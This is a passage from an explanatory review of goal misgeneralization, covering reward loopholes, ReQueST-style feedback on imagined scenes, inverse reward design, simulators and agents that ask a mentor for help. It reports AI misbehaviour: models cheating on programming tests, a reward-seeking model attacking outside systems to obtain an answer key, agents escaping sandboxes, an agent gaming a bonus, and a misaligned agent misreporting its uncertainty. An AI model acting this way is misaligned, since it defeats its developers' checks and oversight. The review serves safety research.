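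The effect of the penalties carried over only partly to other work. On a separate set of programming problems, the model cheated in 3% of its passing solutions before it saw the examples, 38% after uncorrected training, and 15% with the largest penalty.

Leaving loopholes open without correction carries larger risks. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on 80 environments with known loopholes. In simulated tests, the model then attacked outside computer systems to obtain an answer key. Developers therefore have good reason to close the loopholes they find, and some also use monitoring. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers deleted later versions of the code that might contain the solution, used a separate agent to search the tasks for remaining weaknesses, and kept auditing during training.

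Neither Wong and colleagues nor Khalifa and colleagues report giving the same new loophole to a corrected model and a model that had never encountered one, then comparing how soon each starts to exploit it. That comparison would be the most informative about learned goals.

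## Testing a goal on imagined or simulated behaviour

A person can judge behaviour that never took place. In the corridor example, designers can show a picture of the agent fetching a coin beside the drop to someone who knows whether that deserves a reward. The agent doesn't have to enter a side passage and risk falling. Choosing which situation to show is harder, because designers often don't know which one would expose a wrong goal.

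### How ReQueST works

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, automated the choice. Their method, ReQueST, is meant for tasks where the agent knows neither the reward nor which states are unsafe. A person knows both, but that person's time is expensive. The method has five steps:

1. Train an environment model on recorded behaviour. It predicts what each action leads to, so it works as a learned simulator.
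2. Use the environment model to compose imagined runs that would be informative to ask about.
3. Have the person label each step of these runs as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and return to step 2 until the person is satisfied with its predictions.
5. Deploy the agent, which plans its actions with the two models.

Ideally, step 2 would pick the runs with the highest value of information, but nobody can compute that for realistic tasks, so Reddy and colleagues use four simpler criteria. The last column of the table lists what each might produce in the corridor if the reward model has learned that the end is good.

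| What the imagined run maximises | Why it helps | Possible corridor scene |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the reward model | The label is likely to change the model | The agent on a coin in a side passage |
| Predicted reward | It exposes behaviour that the model overrates | The agent at the end, with no coin there |
| Predicted harm (low reward) | It adds examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary data | The agent going over the drop |
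| Novelty | It covers situations unlike those already labelled | The agent in a part of the level that no record shows |

For each criterion, the algorithm searches for the run τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is the score on that criterion, p is the probability of the run according to the environment model, and λ sets how realistic the run has to be. With λ at zero, the run can include impossible moves, such as a jump across the map.

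The reward model consists of four networks and counts as uncertain where they disagree. If all four have learned that the end is good, they may also agree about the side passage, in which case the uncertainty criterion will miss it. But the second criterion can still select a scene of an agent at an empty end for the person to label. Once the person labels that scene neutral, being at the end no longer accounts for the earlier rewards, and the networks may start to disagree about the coin.

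### The navigation and driving tests

Reddy and colleagues saw a similar correction in a navigation task, where the agent has to cross a square to a goal region while avoiding a trap. The initial demonstrations all started in the lower left corner and moved up and to the right into the goal, so the reward model also rated going further in that direction, past the goal, as good. The first runs that maximised predicted reward therefore ended in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error.

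In the final test the agent started in the opposite corner, near the trap. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state although the agent had visited none of them in training, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods could get feedback only on states the agent reached from its usual starting corner, so they learned about none of the unsafe states. Their agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time and never reached the goal.

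ReQueST also did better than both comparison methods in Car Racing, a video game in which the agent sees the track from above and should stay on the road. The comparison agents rarely visited unsafe states, so their reward models couldn't reliably distinguish good driving from bad. Runs with low predicted reward, in which the car left the road as fast as possible, helped ReQueST most.

The users in these experiments were simulated by a program that knew the true reward, so the results show that well-chosen questions contain enough information, but not that people can answer them. The navigation task was also unusually easy to simulate, because Reddy and colleagues wrote its environment model by hand, set λ to zero, and made each question about a single jump from the start to some point on the map.

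In tests where the navigation agents started from the usual corner instead, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, so developers who evaluated only in the training environment would have seen no reason to use it.

### Human judges

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors. The agent had to collect three apples in a first-person 3D arena, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

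Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, with instructions to look at everything and stay away from the edge. Their recordings trained the environment model. Contractors then spent only 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve for each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The first 500 curves were for clips of random actions, and the next 200 were for clips that maximised or minimised the predicted reward.

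The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but even in the easiest arena it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced unsafe events in training by a factor of 3 to 20, and the remaining ones were all mistakes by the contractors.

In another version, the arena contained two blocks, and the distance between them determined an ordinary agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements of imagined scenes, not the blocks.

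The imagined clips still had to contain the right events. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. When contractors gave simple labels instead of curves, the reward model had only those few examples of success to learn from, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple.

A more recent method lets a person create the scenes. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues had a user drive the Car Racing car inside a learned simulator, sometimes deliberately leaving the road. Ten episodes took about five minutes. By comparison, ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computation for a single 50-step clip, or about four hours for the 75 clips used to get its best results.

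The user then compared 500 pairs of clips, which took about 66 minutes, and marked any clip that was unsafe. Comparisons decided by safety had more weight in training the reward model. The car learned to slow down for bends and spent less time on the grass, but lost some speed. Training caused no unsafe steps in the actual game, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass.

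The driver's understanding of the game replaced ReQueST's search. The driver's clips were also more varied, scoring 25.6 on a measure of diversity compared with 14.4 for ReQueST's. Relying on the driver works well for dangers the driver knows about. But a driver who hasn't thought of the situation where a proxy goal differs from the intended one might never drive into it, so ReQueST's automatic search could still be useful.

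### Somebody has to explore first

Training an environment model requires data, and collecting it can be dangerous. In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues trained their model on random driving, which could visit unsafe states. They point out that designers can reuse the model for any number of later tasks. In the corridor, 100 exploratory trips into side passages caused one fall on average. If ten tasks share the resulting model, the average is 0.1 falls per task. Someone still has to permit the exploratory trips.

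Rahtz and colleagues tested whether designers could use only safe recordings. They removed every recording in which a contractor fell or touched a block, then trained new models and collected new feedback. The agent was about as safe as before. Contractors had been asked to give a low score as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, so training the reward model didn't require examples of falls.

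That solution requires a warning zone around the danger. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where a safe state becomes unsafe almost instantly. Designers could record the robot dropping plastic cups and hope that the model generalises. Kazantzidis and colleagues likewise recommend including past failures or controlled accidents, and some of their own 600 recordings were deliberately unsafe.

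Imagined scenes can correct what the corridor agent values even when the environment model is poor. A person shown a rough picture of a coin in a side passage can say that the agent should want the coin. However, the picture does not show how often the agent would fall on the way, and the agent needs to know that risk before it can decide whether to enter.

Suppose a fall loses the agent 50 coins. With the true risk of 1%, entering a passage is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49. If the environment model's estimate of the risk is 3%, entering appears to be worth 0.97 − 0.03 × 50 = −0.53. An agent that planned with this model would run to the end even if its reward model were perfect, and it would look just like an agent with the proxy goal.

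*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls an environment model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that when the set of possible policies is large, such reversals are essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks every pair correctly or is too crude to rank any. It also derives a planning horizon within which reversals stay below a chosen size, so short imagined runs are easier to trust than long ones.

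### What a person may misjudge

People can help correct the environment model, but it matters what they are asked. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes an imagined run through a maze in which the agent reaches the goal sooner by passing through a wall. If people are asked which of two runs does the task better, they may choose this one, which reinforces the error. In *RENEW*, people therefore judge which run is more realistic, and their answers are used to correct the predicted movements.

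In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%. A program with access to the true dynamics answered them. People would probably be good at spotting an agent walking through a wall, but they couldn't tell a 1% risk of falling from a 3% risk by watching a clip.

Blurred images caused a different problem for Rahtz and colleagues. Apples in the imagined clips flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors were instructed to give a score of zero when they couldn't tell what was happening and to treat a half-visible apple as absent. These rules are sensible, but an environment model is likely to produce its least clear images for situations with little data, so the scenes that could contradict a proxy may often get an uninformative label.

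The average accuracy of labels is a poor measure of whether they can correct a goal, because mistakes matter more in some scenes than in others. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of clips in which both cars stayed on the road, their method lost only a little performance. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the method tolerated error rates up to 10% but broke down after 15%. In the corridor, a rater who misjudged every side-passage coin would still judge 97% of scenes correctly if the scenes were drawn in the same proportions as in training.

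People may be unable to judge some behaviour at all. Reddy and colleagues mention running a public transit system and planning a sequence of drug treatments, where the consequences take too long to appear in a clip. Rahtz and colleagues add that future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognise.

### From a corrected reward model to the agent's goal

Correcting the reward model is not enough to correct a policy's goal, since the CoinRun agent learned its proxy goal from a correct reward. If developers train a policy on imagined corridor levels in the usual proportions, 97 of every 100 levels still have the coin at the end, so the policy can learn the same proxy goal. Developers also have to raise the share of side-passage levels, which they can do safely in imagination, for instance with an adversary that selects levels.

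ReQueST avoids part of this problem because it has no separately trained policy. At each decision, Rahtz and colleagues' agent simulates 128 action sequences of 100 steps each, chooses the one with the highest predicted reward, and carries out the first half of it before planning again. It therefore pursues whatever the reward model scores highly, within the limits of the environment model.

The reward model can still learn a proxy. Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colours of the game after training. Their car drove competitively when either the road or the grass had a new colour, but much worse when both did. The researchers think the reward model had probably learned to associate grey with the road and green with danger. Every label had been correct about the road, but no scene had shown road and grass in other colours.

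Rahtz and colleagues had trouble telling whether a reward model was good. Its error on held-out labels correlated poorly with how well the agent did, partly because the labelled scenes didn't represent the places the agent went. In the end they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which would defeat the purpose on a real robot.

The researchers also found a loophole in a bonus they had written for eating apples. The agent received the bonus when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly fell, as it would if an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes collected the bonus without eating by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. Designers therefore need to test the complete agent, as well as the reward model, in imagined scenes.

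### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can also stay safe by doubting its reward without asking anybody about it. In *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced, the agent treats the reward that designers wrote as a clue to what they want. It assumes that designers chose that reward because it led to good behaviour in the training environment:

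P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in training)

The return is what an agent following the written reward would earn under the true reward, and β is how skilled the agent assumes its designers are. The agent uses this formula to infer a range of possible true rewards. If the same behaviour would score equally well in training under two of these rewards, the written reward gives the agent little reason to favour one over the other.

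The main example is a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. Its designer forgot that there might be lava, and none appears in training, so the robot can infer that lava could have any reward. It samples a set of possible reward functions, scores each step of a route by the lowest reward any of them gives it, and takes the route with the highest total.

On test maps with 5% lava, a robot that followed the written reward literally often drove through the lava. The cautious robot avoided it reliably in the simplest version, and also avoided it when given raw sensor readings instead of a separate feature for lava. Both robots did worse when the designer based the reward on the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and the target. The literal robot could head for lava that the classifier had mistaken for the target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference because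 it had to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels rather than the raw readings.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reasoning about badly written rewards also applies to the corridor if every training coin lay at the end. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" are then equally plausible goals. In a deployment level with a coin in a side passage, entering the passage is worth 1 under the first goal and 0 under the second, while running on is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Both actions have a worst case of 0, so an agent that compares worst cases has no reason to prefer either. If it also considers it possible that side passages are bad, entering has the lower worst case and the agent stays out.

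This agent is better informed than one with a settled proxy goal because it accounts for what its training left uncertain. But it will keep missing half of the coins in deployment, since it cannot learn which goal is right by avoiding the passages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as readily as lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on their method in that direction. ReQueST uses the same kind of uncertainty to generate questions, so the two methods could work together, with the agent avoiding unfamiliar things until somebody has labelled them.

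### Rehearsing in a simulator

Designers can also put the whole agent into a simulated situation and watch what it does. This used to require a hand-built simulator, but learned models now provide some of the simulation. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) surveys systems that train and test robot policies in learned models. One of them, LUMOS, trains skills in such a model and transfers them to a real robot without further tuning.

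Simulated tests can predict average performance well. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) let robot policies act inside a video-generating model and had a second model score the results. These scores had a correlation of 0.989 with those from real robots. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) cautions that predicted and real success rates don't always match, although the predictions are useful for ranking policies.

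A simulator that ranks policies well by average performance can still fail to reveal a proxy goal. In the training corridor, the end-seeking policy collects 97 coins per 100 levels and the coin-seeking policy collects nearly 100, so a simulator that is off by three coins could rank them equally. If half of the simulated levels have a coin in a side passage, the difference is 50 coins, and even a crude simulator would show it. The choice of scenes to simulate can therefore matter more than the simulator's accuracy.

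*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) shows how designers can choose scenes to look for unsafe behaviour. The researchers edited images of a robot's workspace to add hazards, then used a video model to predict what the robot's policy would do. In one scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the model predicted that the robot's gripper would touch a person's hand. When the researchers rebuilt the scenes with real props, they saw the unsafe behaviour the model had predicted. They could discover the fault without putting anyone's hand near the robot, but they had to think of adding a hand to the image.

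For AI agents that work on computers, the equivalent is a sandbox, a closed test environment in which their actions should not affect real systems. Agents have escaped sandboxes in several recent cases, including one reported in ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), so the sandbox itself must be secure.

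## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Designers who test an agent in imagined or simulated scenes may overlook a situation that matters. The deployed agent can identify some of these situations itself. It works alone while its surroundings look familiar. When they don't, it stops and asks a supervisor, or takes a default action known to be safe, such as standing still.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a coffee-making robot that always had a clear worktop in training and now finds a vase on it. The training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so the robot can't work out the answer alone. A person who watched the robot constantly could step in, but people can't watch every agent and may react too slowly. If each agent asks for help only when it needs to, one person can supervise many of them.

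### Asking for help in CoinRun

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this approach on the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the right-hand wall. They trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. At any step of a test level, the first agent could ask the mentor to choose its action. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels. The researchers did not penalize the agent for asking, but they compared methods with the agent asking on the same share of steps.

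The first five criteria used the agent's own action probabilities. The agent asked for help when its most likely action, or the action it had picked, had a low probability or a low raw score, or when the probabilities were spread over many actions. The researchers set the thresholds using the training levels. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile led the agent to ask for help on about 20% of steps.

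With each of the five criteria, the agent earned more reward than it did without help, even when it seldom asked, and no criterion was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, although the coin's position in the middle of the level was the only thing that had changed.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to pack ordinary observations into a tight cluster and gives a high score to anything far from the centre. It barely beat the action-based criteria when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels, but did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image. However, an agent that asked for help at random with a fixed probability on every step did about as well as the detector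 and significantly better than the action-based criteria. Random requests probably brought help early in the level, before the agent had missed the coin.

To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when the mentor should act. Nobody could do this in a real deployment, but both programs far outperformed every other method:

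| What the program received | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The first program had learned to ask about coins, while the second asked for help near ledges, where many of the coins were, and its questions did not seem to depend on the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin. That may be slightly too strong, since Langosco and colleagues found that the coin had a small effect on their agent, but it fits the T-maze experiments, in which a network stopped using a signal it no longer needed for reward. A detector that reads only the agent's internal state can't react to information the network has discarded.

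### Confident in the wrong goal

Plaut also reports a follow-up study, led by Pavel Czempin, in which the mentor kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked. The baseline was an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control. Deep SVDD and a detector based on an ensemble of networks did not beat this baseline. The best results came from two simple methods, one in which the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability and one in which it asked with a fixed probability on every step.

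The second of these is the rule used as the random baseline in the earlier paper. It works because the longer the agent spends in a level, the more likely it is to have asked for help. If it asks on 0.5% of steps, it has a 26% chance of asking in a level that it finishes in 60 steps, and a 92% chance in one that lasts 500. An agent that has reached the wall without finding the coin is in one of these long levels. The change in who keeps control may also explain why the probability criterion did better this time, since a mentor who takes over at the wall can walk back to the coin, which isn't possible with control of only a single step.

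Plaut points out that randomly deciding at each step whether to ask for help works only because reaching the wall is harmless. If the wall killed the agent, asking after a long and fruitless run would be too late. He suggests making the wall deadly in CoinRun to test methods under harder conditions, and describes the success of all current methods as moderate at best.

An agent can be confident about how to pursue its goal even when the goal is wrong. Suppose the corridor agent turns into side passages with probability 0.001. When it reaches a passage with a coin in it, its most likely action is to run past, with probability 0.999. If it asks for help only when the probability of its most likely action is below 0.9, it runs past without asking. It might ask at a wet patch of floor, where it is unsure which of two ways to take, but the answer would only help it reach the end of the corridor,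 not correct its goal.

Confidence is a better guide in other settings. Plaut and his co-authors tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found that the probability of the chosen answer predicted whether it was correct. The models' uncertainty was about the question the researchers wanted answered, whereas the CoinRun agent could be certain of its route and still be solving the wrong task.

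### Guarantees for an agent with a mentor

Theorists have proved that asking for help can work if the agent can recognise unfamiliar situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of situations, any of which could end in irreparable harm. The agent's payoff at each step is its probability of avoiding catastrophe then, so the product of all the payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes these payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

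Their central assumption is local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ is the payoff, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L sets how quickly advice loses its value with distance.

This assumption is not enough by itself. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help in the next. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess has, on average, only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but after about 450,000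 wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided one is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. The agent's total added risk of catastrophe over the mentor's then approaches zero as the number of steps grows, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal or explain anything. But the guarantee only limits how much riskier the agent is than the mentor, so it is of little use unless the mentor is almost always safe.

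Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments where some mistakes are permanent and nothing ever resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap is charged for everything it misses afterwards. Over T steps, both the shortfall and the number of questions grow at most roughly in proportion to

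T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both therefore shrink to nothing as a share of T, but slowly if n is large. Ignoring constant factors, the share of steps with a question is:

| Dimensions | After a million steps | After a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

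Their algorithm avoids the problem of misplaced confidence by ignoring the agent's confidence. A learned policy proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor. In the corridor, suppose the policy proposes running past a coin in a side passage. The mentor has run on only in levels with the coin at the end. If the agent can distinguish this level from those, it asks the mentor, regardless of its confidence in the proposed action.

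The guarantee therefore depends on how the agent measures similarity. Suppose the mentor keeps running when the coin is at the end of the level. If the agent copies that action when the coin is in a fenced-off side passage, it loses a whole coin, so local generalization requires the two levels to be at least 1/L apart. Comparing raw images would put them close together, since they differ by a few pixels. A measure that puts them far apart has to treat the coin's position as important, which the end-seeking agent never learned to do. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

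### A pessimist that defers to its mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that decides when to ask a mentor for help without using a measure of similarity. The agent keeps a list of possible worlds, each with a probability that it updates from experience. It selects worlds from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those worlds. It also keeps probabilities for what the mentor might do. It hands over to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than its own cautious policy would, or when that policy has zero value in the worst case.

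To see the effect of β in the corridor, suppose that every training coin lay at the end, and that the agent assigns a probability of 96% to "reaching the end is rewarded" and 4% to "getting the coin is rewarded". It then meets a coin in a side passage. With β = 0.95, the first possibility alone passes the threshold, so the agent ignores the second and runs on to the end. With β = 0.97, it has to consider both, and because every action then earns nothing in the worst case, it asks for help. If the coin is the true source of reward, the less pessimistic agent can still correct itself, but only after it has reached the empty end and observed no reward.

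Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove a safety result. For any event E in a very broad class, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor having chosen the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent first gave to the true world, and c depends on how hard E is to describe. The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the true one until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. As long as a pessimistic agent considers this world possible, it has no reason to cause E. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping the risk below 1% takes a β above 0.99999.

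Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise danger, only to avoid causing it. However, the agent's lists must include the true world and the mentor's real policy from the start, and the calculation is intractable for all but very simple lists. The agent also may not enter a side passage until the mentor has done so, so the mentor's habits limit what the agent can discover.

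*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains why an agent might leave exploration to somebody else. An agent that must eventually behave optimally in every computable environment can never stop testing any course of action, because one more attempt might reveal a much better reward. The paper proves that, unless near-perfect reward is available for ever, such an agent will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. For a capable agent, losing that ability would mean losing much of its power to act.

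Their alternative, Mentee, explores only by letting the mentor act. It is more likely to hand over control the more it expects to learn about the world and the mentor's policy. It too ends up performing at least as well as its mentor, and it asks for help at a rate that falls to zero. Asking when it expects to learn is better suited to correcting goals than asking when it lacks confidence, since an agent can be sure of its next move and still expect to learn from watching somebody else's. But Mentee has to consider it possible that the mentor will do something different.

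### Declining to act

A mentor may be unavailable or take too long to answer. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor and can only abstain or follow a policy it already has. They measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from one in which the policy is known to do well, and they assume that reward changes gradually with distance.

Their algorithm follows the policy within a trusted region and abstains outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of T, the number of decisions the agent will face, so an agent with a longer future explores further. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and permanently abandons a cell once the evidence shows that acting there does harm. With n dimensions, total regret grows at most roughly in proportion to

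T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

The second term covers situations too unfamiliar to test. Average regret falls to zero if the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. No algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent has no safe place to start.

Suppose the corridor agent's policy is to fetch the coin, and a side passage lies at a distance of 8. With 1,000 levels ahead, the radius is 6.9, so the agent enters none of the side passages. It passes about 500 coins in deployment and learns nothing from them. With 10,000 levels ahead, the radius is 9.2, so the agent goes in, finds the fence and keeps collecting coins.

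Now suppose the agent's policy is to run to the end. Following the policy past a coin in a side passage earns 0, and so does abstaining. The agent has zero regret because fetching the coin is not one of its two options. The algorithm learns when to follow a policy but never changes it, so it can restrain an agent that has a proxy goal but cannot correct the goal.

Abstaining can still prevent harm with little loss of helpfulness. Plaut describes a study, led by Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri, that tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as email or a web browser. When instructed to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information, the models scored an average of 0.40 higher on safety and 0.03 lower on helpfulness, on scales from 0 to 3. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The study didn't compare these prompts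 with a general reminder to be careful, so quitting itself may not account for the whole gain.

### Using the answers to correct the goal

In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, the mentor's action replaced the agent's, but the agent's policy stayed the same. The follow-up study also treated every level separately. This kind of help can prevent a mistake without changing the goal that caused it.

Suppose the deployed corridor agent asks for help at every side passage with a coin in it, and the mentor fetches the coin. Together they collect 100 coins per 100 levels. After 1,000 levels the mentor has fetched about 500 coins, and the agent would still run past the next one if nobody answered. Developers who looked only at the joint score would miss this fault, but they could find it in the record of questions, because the agent wouldn't keep asking the same thing if it had learned the answer.

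Training the agent on the 500 trips would supply the evidence that its own behaviour kept out of the data. PPO can't use the trips directly, but imitation or off-policy learning can. Mixed with 10,000 old training levels, the trips would make up just under 5% of the data. That share might correct some proxies but not others, judging by the grid-world results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who used a different kind of training. The developers might therefore have to give the trips extra weight.

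Asking for help could also teach the agent a new proxy goal. If the agent asks only when the side passage contains a coin, it will always see the mentor enter the passage. Those demonstrations fit "enter every side passage" as well as they fit "get the coin". To distinguish the two goals, the agent also needs to see the mentor run past an empty passage, but it would have no reason to ask for help there.

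In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, the agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and also at random moments. When a situation is unfamiliar, the agent takes the mentor's action and adds the situation to its list of familiar ones. In the version they describe in full, only the answers to the random questions change the learned policy. Each time a candidate policy disagrees with one of these answers, the algorithm divides that policy's weight by about 2.7.

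Suppose that "go to the end" and "get the coin" are the only candidate policies and start with equal weight. Levels with the coin at the end don't change the weights, however many there are, because both policies match the mentor there. After the mentor answers five questions in levels where the policies differ, "go to the end" has less than 1% of the weight. The policies differ in half of the deployment levels, so getting those five answers takes about ten random questions. This result isn't guaranteed for a neural network, which may never have learned "get the coin" as a candidate.

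Researchers do not yet know whether demonstrations can correct a proxy goal in a neural network after it asks for help. Plaut lists this as a future project and knows of no study that has tried it on goal misgeneralization. He suggests starting with CoinRun and existing methods of learning from demonstrations.

He also concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He intends the approach for training, to produce an agent that is unsure of its objective and so has a reason to ask. He does not intend it to catch an agent that already has a settled goal of its own. For such an agent, designers can choose at random when the mentor answers, whether or not the agent asks.
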